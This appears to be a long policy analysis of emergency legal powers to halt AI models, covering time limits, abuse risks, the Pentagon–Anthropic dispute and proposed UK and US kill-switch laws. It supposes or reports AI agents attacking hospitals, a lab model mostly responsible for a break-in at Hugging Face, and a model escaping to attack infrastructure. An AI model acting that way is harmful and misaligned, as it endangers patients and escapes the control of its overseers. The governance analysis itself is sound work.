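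Alexander accepted that ministers could replace the regulations with an Act if an emergency was likely to last a long time. Both sides therefore agreed that emergency regulations could serve until Parliament legislated, but disagreed about whether ministers should be forced to seek an Act. In Britain, 30 days should normally be long enough to pass one for AI. Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in three sitting days, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Parliament was not given enough of a say on Coronavirus Act*, and the steelworks Act of 2025 in one. The US Congress is less dependable; Senator Paul blocked a shutdown bill in September 2026.

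An Act passed quickly can also have weaker limits than the regulations it replaces. Sinclair notes that critics of the coronavirus bill objected to its two-year life, contrasting it with the frequent renewals that the 2004 Act requires. William Wragg, who chaired the Commons public administration committee, later complained that MPs had not been able to debate the Coronavirus Act's provisions properly since passing it. A report published by UK Parliament says that emergency powers are "lent, not granted" to ministers, who should return them as quickly and completely as possible. An AI Act passed quickly should therefore have its own end date.

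A short limit can also be seen as dangerous, because when the regulations lapse, the developer can restart the model without showing that it is safe. Lifland thinks the main goal should be to prevent the most dangerous systems until people know with high confidence how to build them safely, and a fixed expiry date of 30 March does not depend on whether they know this. The objection is strongest if the legislature is deadlocked, because the model would come back online even if most members wanted some restriction but could not agree on the details.

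Removing the time limit would let a halt last as long as the risk, but it would also let ministers keep a company closed until they chose to declare it safe. Short limits are the better choice for a law that covers every kind of crisis, including ones in which the government's fears turn out to be wrong. Ministers could not extend the 30-day limit themselves because, as the Cabinet Office notes, any change to the 2004 Act would require another Act. A government should therefore have some idea of what will replace a halt before beginning one.

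### What could a short halt achieve?

A month is long enough for a lot of security work. OpenAI tightened its controls in about that time after the incident of September 2026. According to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic used its six-week delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and moved over 100 staff to safety work. During a compulsory halt, investigators could also secure copies of the model, study its logs and test it on isolated machines, while hospitals or grid operators fixed weaknesses in their own systems.

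A short halt would slow AI progress much less. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, has a model of how quickly AI might automate its own development. It predicts that delaying one large training run by six weeks, while other research continues, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Researchers can improve their methods during the delay, so the run starts from a better position.

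Repeated delays have a larger effect. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model to test a waiting period before each new AI model can help with research. In the model, waiting 60 days each time delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and waiting 14 days delayed it by 37. The effect was limited because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. All these figures come from one forecasting model and are very uncertain, but the same reasoning applies to a halt order. To gain a full 90 days, a government would have to stop nearly all of a developer's research, and its rivals' too. A court would be much less likely to accept that as proportionate than an order to stop one run.

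### Restarting on a known date

A developer that knows when the halt will end can plan for it. Its staff can prepare data and test ideas on small models, then resume the interrupted run from the last saved copy. If fixing the problem properly would take two months and the regulations lapse in one, the company might prefer to wait. It might also spend the month lobbying whichever House seemed more likely to reject a renewal.

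A known end date also makes the company more likely to obey. Investors and customers may tolerate a month's interruption, but an open-ended order would give the company a stronger reason to fight in court or move its training abroad. The government could strengthen the incentive to comply by promising to end the halt early once independent testers had confirmed the repair. In June 2026, Anthropic regained permission to offer Fable 5 abroad after it trained a new filter, so it had a commercial reason to finish the work quickly.

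An early release would not help if the developer refused to make the repair. The government would then need to pass a new law before the regulations lapsed or win another vote to renew them. If ministers waited until the fourth week to introduce a bill, the developer would have good reason to think it could wait for the regulations to lapse.

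## How could emergency powers over AI be abused?

The longer a halt lasts, the more chances a government has to misuse it. Ministers could stop a critic's model and spare a friendly company's, take over a system instead of switching it off, cut people off from information, or keep their special powers after the danger has passed. Governments have already done or threatened similar things under other laws. Research also links emergencies to democratic decline, but how much of the decline they cause is unclear.

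### Do emergencies damage democracy?

*When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 59% more likely to erode, or become less democratic, under a state of emergency. The increase is relative, so if 5 in 100 democracies would erode in an ordinary year, for example, about 8 in 100 would erode under a state of emergency.

The main doubt about this finding is reverse causation. A leader who already plans to weaken the courts may declare an emergency to help do so, and a country in serious turmoil may be losing its democracy anyway. Turkey, which Lührmann and Rooney discuss in an article about the United States, shows how hard it is to tell cause from effect. Its government declared an emergency after a failed coup in July 2016, kept it for two years and dismissed more than 100,000 public employees. But it had been prosecuting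 journalists and pressuring judges long before the coup attempt. The researchers accept that an emergency may be a symptom of democratic decline, but they think it may also speed up that decline.

*Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, looks at several ways terrorist attacks might weaken a democracy. It tentatively puts less weight on emergency powers than on the growth of the state's security apparatus and the damage to democratic politics. If AI attacks had similar effects, a permanent expansion of surveillance might do more harm than a short halt order.

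Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, partly avoided the problem of reverse causation by studying natural disasters, since governments do not cause events such as earthquakes. After allowing for the severity of each disaster, they were surprised to find that more people died in countries whose constitutions gave the executive more advantages in an emergency. They thought the most plausible explanation was that governments used disasters as a pretext to gain power. They also found that basic rights suffered more where emergencies were easier to declare.

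That still doesn't prove that strong powers cause the harm, because a country with weak institutions might both give its president wide powers and cope badly with floods. The study covers constitutional emergency powers, while those in Britain, Canada and California come from ordinary statutes.

In a third study, *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) examined how often governments break their own emergency rules, and classified 115 of 853 declarations, or about 13%, as unlawful. They found that autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. Among 97 emergencies declared over domestic events, unlawful declarations were more likely during recessions and where the constitution allowed emergencies on more grounds.

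Unlawful emergencies were also more likely in countries where a second chamber had to approve the emergency. This may be simply because a government that needs two votes has one more rule it can break, and not because a second vote encourages abuse. Unlawfulness is a poor measure of harm. Canada's unlawful emergency in 2022 lasted nine days, while a leader with a loyal parliament can do lasting damage without breaking any rule.

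### Stopping a critic's model

If agents built on Larch, the invented model from earlier examples, attacked hospitals, ministers would have a good reason to stop Larch. They would abuse the power if they also stopped another model because its developer had criticised them, or let a political ally keep an equally dangerous model online.

France has used emergency powers against people who had nothing to do with the emergency. In November 2015, two weeks after terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris, the government put at least 24 climate activists under house arrest during a United Nations climate conference. Nobody accused them of terrorism. The government argued that the police were too busy guarding against attacks to also deal with violent protests. The Conseil d'État upheld several of these orders in December, ruling that the threat each person posed did not have to be related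 to the danger that had led to the emergency.

British ministers would have less freedom, because every provision in their regulations must deal with an aspect or effect of the emergency. A minister who disliked a company could still claim that its model might attack next.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 is the closest example involving AI. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. A few days later he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk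 under two procurement laws.

On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside one designation. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) holds that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo that a senior official wrote after two of the three measures Anthropic was challenging. He complained, among other things, that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

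The government had also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so it had little reason other than distrust to single out one developer. The law required Hegseth to find that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, but the judge found no record of which ones he had considered. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, the official who had written the memo emailed Anthropic's chief executive to say that they were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

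On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that a company can be a supply-chain risk without any bad motive. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training and could therefore make the model refuse tasks the military needed. It also found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of its views on regulation. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress had meant to cover subversion and deceit, not a supplier that was open about its restrictions. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

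Supporters of the Pentagon say it could not depend on a supplier that kept control over lawful military operations. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) criticises the California judge for giving this uncertainty too little weight. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

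Neither procurement law is an emergency law. The military is entitled to choose its suppliers, so removing Claude from military systems is much easier to defend than forbidding contractors to deal with Anthropic at all. People who want a halt power should worry about how broadly the appeals court read the statute. If a law let ministers stop any model that posed a "risk", they might use it against a company that nobody suspected of wanting to cause harm.

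### Taking control of a model

At the February meeting, Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without its restrictions. The Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets presidents direct companies to supply what national defence requires. The California judge found it hard to see how the same company could be both essential to national security and a threat to it. Hegseth never carried out the threat, but he announced on 27 February that Anthropic would continue to serve the Pentagon for up to six months.

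General emergency laws could make a takeover easier because many let officials requisition property. President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to keep them running. If British officials took over the machines running Larch, they might also gain access to its weights. An intelligence agency might find a model that can break into hospital networks useful and be reluctant to give it up.

A government could ban an AI model for everyone else and keep using it itself. The draft British order in an earlier section lets investigators run Larch on isolated machines, and without a stricter limit, the same clause could allow this. The abuse would be hard to detect because customers cannot see whether officials are still using a copy of a withdrawn model.

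### Cutting off information

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024, claiming to be protecting the country from North Korean sympathisers. The military's first decree banned political activity and put the media under military control. Prosecutors later alleged that Yoon had also told his interior minister to cut off electricity and water to news organisations critical of him.

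Soldiers entered the National Assembly, but 190 of its 300 members got into the chamber, some by climbing over the fence. They voted unanimously to end martial law about two and a half hours after Yoon announced it. He lifted it before dawn, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April.

Switching off an AI model would be less obvious censorship than sending soldiers into a newsroom. Many people now ask chatbots about the news, so a government could make it harder to learn about a protest or an election by taking a popular model offline and calling this a cybersecurity measure. France's TikTok ban in New Caledonia shows that even a democracy may block a whole service because of what some users post.

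Such blocks can also last a long time. In August 2019 India's government cut phone and internet connections in Kashmir as it ended the region's autonomy. It took about 18 months to restore fast mobile internet throughout the region. The Israel Democracy Institute attributes the end of Kashmir's autonomy to emergency measures combined with a constitutional amendment.

A government that had halted a model could offer to let it return if the developer changed how the model answered questions about the government. The developer would be losing money every day and might agree, and the public might never learn about the bargain. Any conditions for restarting a model should therefore be public and concern only the danger that led to the halt.

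### Keeping the powers

A government can keep its emergency powers by declaring a new emergency as the old one ends. In May 2022, shortly before Hungary's pandemic emergency was due to end, parliament amended the constitution to allow emergencies over wars in neighbouring countries. The government then declared one over the war in Ukraine, so it could continue to rule by decree.

A government could do something similar with AI more easily than with most hazards, because developers keep releasing more capable models. Once the hospitals had recovered from Larch, ministers could cite each new model as a reason to keep their powers. Each claim might be plausible, but by repeating it ministers would turn a response to one attack into a permanent licensing system that no legislature had approved.

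### The attack on the British bill in 2003

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act could have been much easier to abuse. When the government published a draft in June 2003, a Guardian editorial called its emergency powers "the greatest threat to civil liberty" that any parliament was likely to consider, according to Statewatch's *Civil Contingencies Bill*. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, objected especially to the draft's definition of an emergency, which included threats to the country's "political, administrative or economic stability".

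Statewatch's *The Civil Contingencies Bill*, which called the bill "Britain's Patriot Act", pointed out that merely disrupting the government's activities could count as a threat under the bill's definition of an emergency. The examples in the definition also did not seem to be exhaustive. Under that wording, a minister might have been able to declare an emergency over an AI model that leaked embarrassing documents or frightened investors.

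The final Act dropped stability as a category of emergency, required a threat of serious damage and limited security emergencies to war and terrorism. It also dropped a clause that would have let ministers treat their regulations as an Act of Parliament for human rights purposes, which would have stopped courts from quashing them. But Parliament left ministers with very broad power to decide what the regulations contain. The changes therefore made it harder to declare a false emergency, but did less to prevent a minister from misusing the powers in a real one.

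### Who should restrain the government?

Legal scholars disagree about whether legislatures, courts or voters can best prevent abuse. Bruce Ackerman, in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), relies mainly on the legislature. He would let the executive act alone only until lawmakers had time to meet. The executive would then need a simple majority vote to continue for about two months, 60% for the next two months, 70% for the two after that, and 80% from then on. South Africa's constitution has a milder version that requires a simple majority for the first extension and 60% for later ones.

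If all 650 British MPs voted under Ackerman's rule, a halt would need 520 votes to continue by its seventh month. A governing party could rarely win such a vote without the opposition, so it would struggle to keep a critic's model offline for partisan reasons. But 131 MPs could also end a halt that was still necessary, and a large developer would know how many MPs it had to persuade.

In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), by contrast, Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that judges and legislators should defer to the executive in an emergency, because it has more information, can act faster and is no worse at weighing security against liberty. They also doubt that emergency powers usually outlast the emergency. In later work, they argue that elections and public opinion restrain presidents.

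The appeals court in Washington reasoned similarly in April 2026, when it refused to suspend the Anthropic designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought one company's financial loss mattered less than the risk of courts managing military technology during a war.

Courts have good reason to defer to the executive on the first night of the live-incident case, when a judge could not quickly work out which model was attacking the hospitals. They have less reason to defer when ministers act against a company they have quarrelled with, since having more information does not make ministers impartial. The four-page memo about Anthropic also suggests that the executive does not always have much information.

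Oren Gross and David Dyzenhaus disagree about whether officials should ever act outside the law. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), Gross argues that officials may break the law in an extreme crisis if they admit it openly and let voters and legislators decide afterwards whether to excuse them or hold them liable. He thinks this is safer than stretching the law, because later governments could use the stretched version too.

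In *The Constitution of Law* (2006), Dyzenhaus argues that governments must remain under the law even in an emergency. He especially criticizes "grey holes", where legal limits exist but are too weak to restrain anyone, because they make arbitrary decisions look lawful.

Gross's approach would suit a minister who had no power to stop Larch but stopped it anyway, then admitted this to Parliament the same night. It would fail if the minister kept the order secret, as the US Commerce Department tried to do with its letter about Fable 5. Dyzenhaus's warning applies to laws for halting AI that require ministers to consider alternatives but give judges no means of checking whether they did. Dyzenhaus's approach is the better guide for AI because officials who misuse a halt are unlikely to admit it.

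### Would it be safer to have no power?

The usual argument for giving governments emergency power over AI, despite the risk of abuse, is that a frightened government without it would improvise. The Fable 5 letter rested on a doubtful reading of export law, and France blocked TikTok without any statute. An improvised order may have no time limit and may never come to a vote. *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) gives some reason to think that rules help, because it reports signs that constitutional limits affected even governments that had taken power in a military coup. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy says that emergency powers increase the risk of abuse, but that using them is not in itself a sign of abuse.

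This reply is a convincing argument for having a lawful power, but not for making that power broad or easy to use. Yoon had a lawful power to declare martial law and misused it anyway. It helped that South Korea's constitution set out how the Assembly could end martial law, so members knew what they had to do that night. If the president had invented a power, they might have spent those hours arguing about who could cancel it.

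The evidence supports several safeguards, although none of it comes from an actual AI halt:

1. **Narrow grounds for declaring an emergency.** The comparative studies link easier declarations to worse treatment of basic rights, and longer lists of grounds to more unlawful emergencies. Both findings are correlations, but they point the same way as the objections to the British draft.
2. **A quick vote that can end the halt.** South Korea is only one case, but a single chamber stopped a president within hours. Canada lets either House end an emergency. In Britain both must agree once they have approved the regulations, which is a weaker check.
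3. **Written reasons for choosing this model.** Ministers should have to connect the model to the danger and explain why they are leaving similar ones online. The French house arrests and the Anthropic designation show what can happen without a firm requirement of this kind.
4. **A ban on using what the government has stopped.** Officials should be able to run a seized model only to investigate or repair the damage, and an outside inspector should check their records. The evidence here is thinner, because Hegseth only threatened to take control of Claude.
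5. **A court hearing while the halt is still in force.** The two courts took about six months to give their full rulings on Anthropic, far longer than most emergency halts would last. A judge should see the government's evidence within days, in a closed session if necessary. This would also give officials a reason to collect the evidence before they sign the order.

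## Should AI have its own emergency power?

A dedicated power over AI would be worth having, mainly because it could make data centres prepare for a shutdown before an attack, which general emergency law cannot do. The most detailed British proposal is Labour MP Alex Sobel's amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, tabled in 2026. It would handle preparation well, but it would control ministers less strictly than the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 does, and it would not help in the warning case. The government rejected a "kill switch" in September 2026, while seeking other powers over AI in the same Bill.

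### The case for a separate law

British ministers could probably make a lawful halt order in the live-incident case under Part 2 of the 2004 Act, but they could not use it to make data centres practise for one in ordinary times. An AI law could require that practice and define in advance when an incident becomes an emergency. Somani and colleagues looked for clear thresholds and did not find them, so a minister using general law would have to choose one in the middle of the crisis.

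Sobel wrote his amendment with ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes him telling The Telegraph that a superintelligence beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike in the harm it inflicts". In Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*, the group's founder, Andrea Miotti, argues that Britain is not truly sovereign over AI if it cannot "pull the plug" on threats within its borders. People can support the amendment without accepting the nuclear comparison, because its wording is mostly about attacks on computer networks, which already happen.

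Eleven other MPs signed it: seven Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent. They included George Freeman, a former Conservative science minister, and John McDonnell, from the left of the Labour Party.

### What Sobel's clause would do

The clause would allow regulations that give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one. Ministers would not have these powers until the regulations were made. If Parliament passed the clause but the government delayed the regulations, the powers would not be available during an attack.

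Under Sobel's wording, the minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that:

1. something has compromised the security or operation of at least one of the computer networks that the Bill covers;
2. an AI system "used or deployed" by a data centre caused this or contributed to it, whether or not it was acting autonomously;
3. the compromise poses a "catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is one with a reasonable likelihood of causing or contributing to large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services; significant damage to the country's defence, intelligence or security capabilities; or severe, large-scale harm to human life. This is a lower threshold than the word "catastrophic" suggests, since AI agents that had stopped surgery at several hospitals would probably meet it even if nobody had died.

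The warning case would fail the first condition, because nothing has yet compromised a network. The second condition excludes even more cases, because an AI system counts as "used or deployed" only if a substantial number of people in the UK, or the organisations that run essential services, can use it. A model that has never left its developer's laboratory does not count, yet a model of that kind was mostly responsible for the July break-in at Hugging Face. If one escaped and attacked British hospitals, the minister could not use the clause unless a model already in use had also contributed.

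Miotti told Computer Weekly's readers that the amendment would also help if the government believed that superintelligent AI was being developed in the UK. The amendment's text does not support this. It mentions superintelligent AI only as a subject for the reports on possible AI emergencies that ministers would have to give Parliament every six months.

**Preparation.** The regulations would have to require shutdown equipment, secure channels and regular exercises at data centres used for AI. Ministers would also publish guidance on how planning and licensing authorities could help. A council might then ask to see a new data centre's shutdown plan before granting it planning permission.

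Within seven days of a direction, the minister would have to give Parliament a report with reasons and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. Neither House would have to vote. The clause sets no end date for a shutdown. A data centre could reopen after it had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another.

The right to apply to the High Court covers only action taken under a separate enforcement power, which ministers could use if they reasonably believed that an operator was breaking the preparation rules or might be about to. They could then close the premises or turn off systems, apparently even if there was no emergency at the time. The operator could ask the court to confirm, change or cancel the minister's action and to order compensation. Computer Weekly reported that operators would get as much notice as possible of a proposed shutdown, but the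 clause requires notice only of action that officials have already taken. A company that received an ordinary emergency direction would have to rely on judicial review, with no stated right to compensation.

### The clause beside Part 2

| | Part 2 of the 2004 Act | Sobel's clause |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the emergency | Anything that threatens serious damage of the listed kinds | An AI system already in use in the UK |
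| Harm still to come | Covered if the emergency is about to occur | Covered only once a network is compromised |
| What ministers can order | Almost anything an Act could | Shutdown of a data centre or an AI system |
| Parliament | Both Houses must approve within seven days and can amend | A report within seven days, then a debate |
| Time limit | 30 days | None |
| Preparation | None until an emergency is close | Equipment, secure channels and drills |
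| Compensation | Ministers decide | The High Court can order it after enforcement action |

Part 2 is better suited to unforeseen emergencies. Suppose a chatbot gave someone working instructions for poisoning a reservoir. No network would be compromised, so Sobel's clause would not apply, but a threat to life is enough for Part 2. Ministers could also use Part 2 to tell network companies to block a foreign server, which a power to shut down data centres and AI systems might not cover.

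The clause works better than a Part 2 order once the minister has signed. The operator would already have the equipment and would have rehearsed. Its lawyers would have less to argue about, because the word "shutdown" would be in the law, whereas a Part 2 order relies on a general power to prohibit activities. The machines would also stay off until somebody had dealt with the cause, so the developer could not just wait 30 days.

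That last advantage is also the clause's biggest weakness. A minister could keep a data centre closed for a year by refusing to accept its repairs, and Parliament would have had only one debate. The drafters could fix this and keep the rest of the clause by making each direction lapse after 30 days unless both Houses approve an extension. They should also limit the enforcement power, so that an operator that missed a drill would be fined rather than closed.

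### Rejection in September

MPs debated the clause on 16 June, along with more than a dozen others. In Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Sobel argues that having data centres in Britain lets the government regulate them, and notes that Greater London is Europe's largest market for them. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, worried that a foreign decision could disrupt Britain's public services. As evidence, she cited the US government's decision four days earlier to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5.

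The government had not endorsed Sobel's clause and was unwilling to accept milder ones. MPs voted 255 to 77 against requiring it to publish a strategy on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The Bill went to the Lords the next day.

There the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones took up the idea in his own amendment. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, citing the BBC, reports that he called it a "vital safety net" to be used only as a last resort. He wanted to make it possible to halt a runaway system before it could compromise critical infrastructure, which is earlier than Sobel's clause would allow.

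The UK government rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for dangerous AI. It argued that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would do little if people could still get or build it elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

This objection is partly right. A switch in a London data centre would stop agents running on British machines, as some are in the live-incident case, but not agents attacking British hospitals from servers in Virginia. Part 2 also has trouble reaching foreign developers, so the objection is no reason to prefer general law. It is a better argument for agreeing with other governments on which systems each would switch off.

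Ministers themselves did not seem wholly convinced that restricting access in Britain would achieve little. A week earlier, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) had reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. It is hard to see why they would want those powers if they expected them to achieve so little.

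### A bill to ban superintelligence

On 8 September, Sobel was due to present a much more ambitious proposal, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. The government would not support that either. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government did not think a ban was the "right approach" but left room for narrower measures on national security. Figueiredo thought the bill was unlikely to become law.

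ControlAI's draft of the bill shows how a law could cover the warning case. The Home Secretary could issue an emergency direction if a model's ability in one of several listed areas has reached "or is approaching" a level that poses a material risk to UK security. The areas include breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies such as biological weapons. The Home Secretary could act before anything had gone wrong, even if the developer had broken no rule. The direction could stop a training run as well as a release.

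The testers' report in the warning case might be enough, but the developer would have grounds to dispute this, because the draft counts only what a model can do "independently", with little meaningful human direction. A model that planned and carried out the attack on the grid would qualify, but one that only answered questions from skilled hackers might not.

The draft requires the Home Secretary to set out the evidence and consider how imminent the risk is and whether something less drastic would work. Anyone who disobeyed a direction could go to prison for up to two years, compared with three months under Part 2. But Parliament would have little control, because the Home Secretary could renew a six-month direction without a vote after giving Parliament a statement of reasons.

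A separate power in the draft, the suspension notice, has no maximum duration. The Home Secretary could use it to stop an activity that was likely to break the new law and might contribute to superintelligence. Such activities could include using AI to automate AI research, which the draft would ban outright.

The government's objection about foreign systems is stronger here than it was against Sobel's clause. The draft creates offences only for activities with a substantial part in the UK, so a developer that trained and released a model entirely from California would commit none. The most obvious company the draft could reach is Google DeepMind, which is based in London. The drafters address this by requiring the government to seek an international ban and to hold ministerial meetings on it twice a year. The British law would then be a first step, useful mainly if other countries followed.

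The draft's permanent ban matters more for the long-run case than its emergency powers. A ban is ordinary legislation, so ministers would not have to claim that a catastrophe with no known date was imminent.

### What the government wanted instead

The government's amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would give it a kind of halting power that applies to a supplier's customers. Under UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), a minister could order a provider of an essential service to stop using, remove or disable a particular supplier's products, wherever in the world the supplier is.

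The trigger is much looser than Sobel's. Ministers could act if a risk to national security "could arise" from using the product, so long as the order was necessary and proportionate. In the warning case, they could therefore tell power companies not to install the new model, but this would not stop a hostile group from using the model against those companies.

The power would also be of limited use in the live-incident case, because the hospitals are victims of the model rather than customers. It might help if the agents had got in through a product the hospitals had bought. Another amendment could be more useful because it would extend the Bill's existing power of direction beyond regulated organisations to others that carry on essential activities or supply essential goods and services. The power of direction might then apply to more of the companies hosting a dangerous model.

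Parliament would normally have to approve in advance which organisations could receive these orders. In an urgent case, ministers could add an organisation immediately, and the addition would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved it. That is four times as long as Part 2 allows for a vote, and the 28 days would not run during long parliamentary breaks. Ministers could start again if they lost the vote. MPs would be voting on who could receive an order rather than on the order itself.

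Ministers could also keep secret an order to stop using a supplier. They could forbid the recipient to reveal it and omit anything that might harm national security from the public notice. An annual report would give the number of orders and the kinds of service involved.

The clause the government tabled on 19 October is mostly about finding problems. Smith objects that it came at the last substantial stage for amendments, leaving roughly one day for real scrutiny in both Houses. A model could fall under the clause as a "critical supplier" if an energy company or data centre used it, and ministers could penalise a developer that refused to test its models. Further regulations would set out the details after consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper.

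Smith also fears that more regulation would delay new models. She cites a governance institute's finding that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. Such delays are a real drawback, particularly for a country that depends on American and Chinese models. But those figures measure the effect of everyday regulation. A power that ministers used once in ten years might delay very little, unless it worried developers so much that they released their models elsewhere first.

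The *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* was introduced in November 2025 and reached the Lords committee stage in September 2026 (UK Parliament, 2025). By late October it was nearing the end of its passage. Parliament was considering inspection and supplier powers, and the government opposed a general kill switch.

### The American proposals

The AI Kill Switch Act is the closest American equivalent to Sobel's clause and, of the main American proposals, the one aimed most directly at an emergency halt. ITPro's *An AI kill switch only solves half the problem with national security* links the Act to the incidents involving OpenAI's agents.

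Three broader bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None was law in early December.

- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require the government's approval before a developer released an advanced model. That would suit the warning case, since the developer could not go ahead while officials were still arguing about the test results.
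- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would also allow the government to block a model but would set no binding federal safety standards. A developer might therefore have trouble predicting what would lead to a block.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It goes furthest towards the long-run case, but most of it would take 18 months to start.

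These bills mainly concern which models may go ahead. A regulator with staff inside the company would probably spot a dangerous model sooner than a minister relying on Part 2. But approving a model in March does little to help if its agents attack hospitals in June, unless the regulator can also withdraw the approval and enforce the withdrawal within hours.

Amodei's outline has a similar emphasis. Besides the waiting period before a much stronger model could help build the next one, he would let the government block risky training. This would cover models the public cannot yet use, which Sobel's clause leaves out. Because his system controls development, a government that adopted it would still need a separate power for a model already causing harm.

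### Could Britain change the general law instead?

The Cabinet Office is due to finish its review of the 2004 Act in 2027, so Parliament could amend the general law rather than write a new one for AI. Some changes would be fairly easy to defend, such as adding cloud computing to the services whose disruption counts as an emergency, bringing data centres into the emergency planning duties in Part 1, and removing the £5,000 limit on fines in Scotland and Northern Ireland.

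It is more difficult to let ministers act on a warning. Parliament could change the general law so that they could act when an emergency was "likely" rather than "about to occur", but the change would apply to every hazard. A government that expected a difficult strike or a large protest in the summer might claim the same powers in the spring. An AI law can avoid this by lowering the threshold for AI alone.

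Hargreaves's comparison between pollution and companies whose decisions could cause an emergency suggests a middle option. A law modelled on pollution control might require any company running a hazardous activity to show that it could stop the activity safely, and let a regulator intervene if it could not. The law would cover an AI developer without defining AI, so it might not go out of date as quickly as one that did.

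It would also be very broad. A bad enough decision at almost any large bank, chemical plant or supermarket chain could cause an emergency, and each company would want to know what the regulator could order. Parliament would probably end up having to name the industries covered, including AI. The review would also come too late for a government that wanted data centres to start rehearsing in 2027, which would do better with a short AI law.

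### Would a dedicated power be too narrow, or too tempting?

Laws written for one hazard tend to be designed around the last incident. Sobel's clause dates from before the July break-in and already misses the kind of model that was mostly responsible, but its definition of an AI system is so wide that it probably covers film-recommendation software. Supporters can reply that ministers would still have Part 2 for anything the clause missed. The two could conflict, because a company might argue that Parliament had considered AI and deliberately left its model out. That argument should usually fail against Part 2's fairly loose last-resort test, but it would be safer for a new Act to state that it leaves Part 2 untouched.

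The more serious objection is that ministers would use a power that was always ready. Part 2 is awkward to use, which may be one reason no minister has misused it. With a secure line to every large data centre, a minister could shut down a company with a single telephone call, perhaps on weak evidence or because of a quarrel. But a government with no such power may improvise, so the best answer is to make the power quick to use but difficult to keep using.

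Clement-Jones has proposed an amendment that would help with this. It would let companies that the government has found in breach of a national security direction appeal to a tribunal, which would decide for itself whether the government was right, rather than only whether it had acted lawfully. The tribunal could hear secret evidence in closed session, with someone appointed to represent the company's interests. The amendment covers breaches and penalties, not the original direction. Extending it to shutdown orders would give a developer a proper hearing on whether its model was responsible.

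A device that can switch off British data centres would attract the same attackers as the hidden kill switches in imported technology that worried MPs in the June debate. One MP described how Norway and Denmark had discovered that hundreds of their buses could be disabled remotely. It might be wiser to give the minister a secure way to send the order but leave the final step to staff at the data centre. That would add a few minutes but make it harder for a hacker to shut down the country's hospitals by impersonating the minister.

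A halt can also deprive defenders of a useful tool. Smith gives the example of researchers who had just used OpenAI's tools to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts think about 70% of websites use. If ministers withdrew a model that security teams were using to repair the hospitals' systems, the order could prolong the crisis. Sobel's clause has no exception for this, so the regulations made under it would need one.

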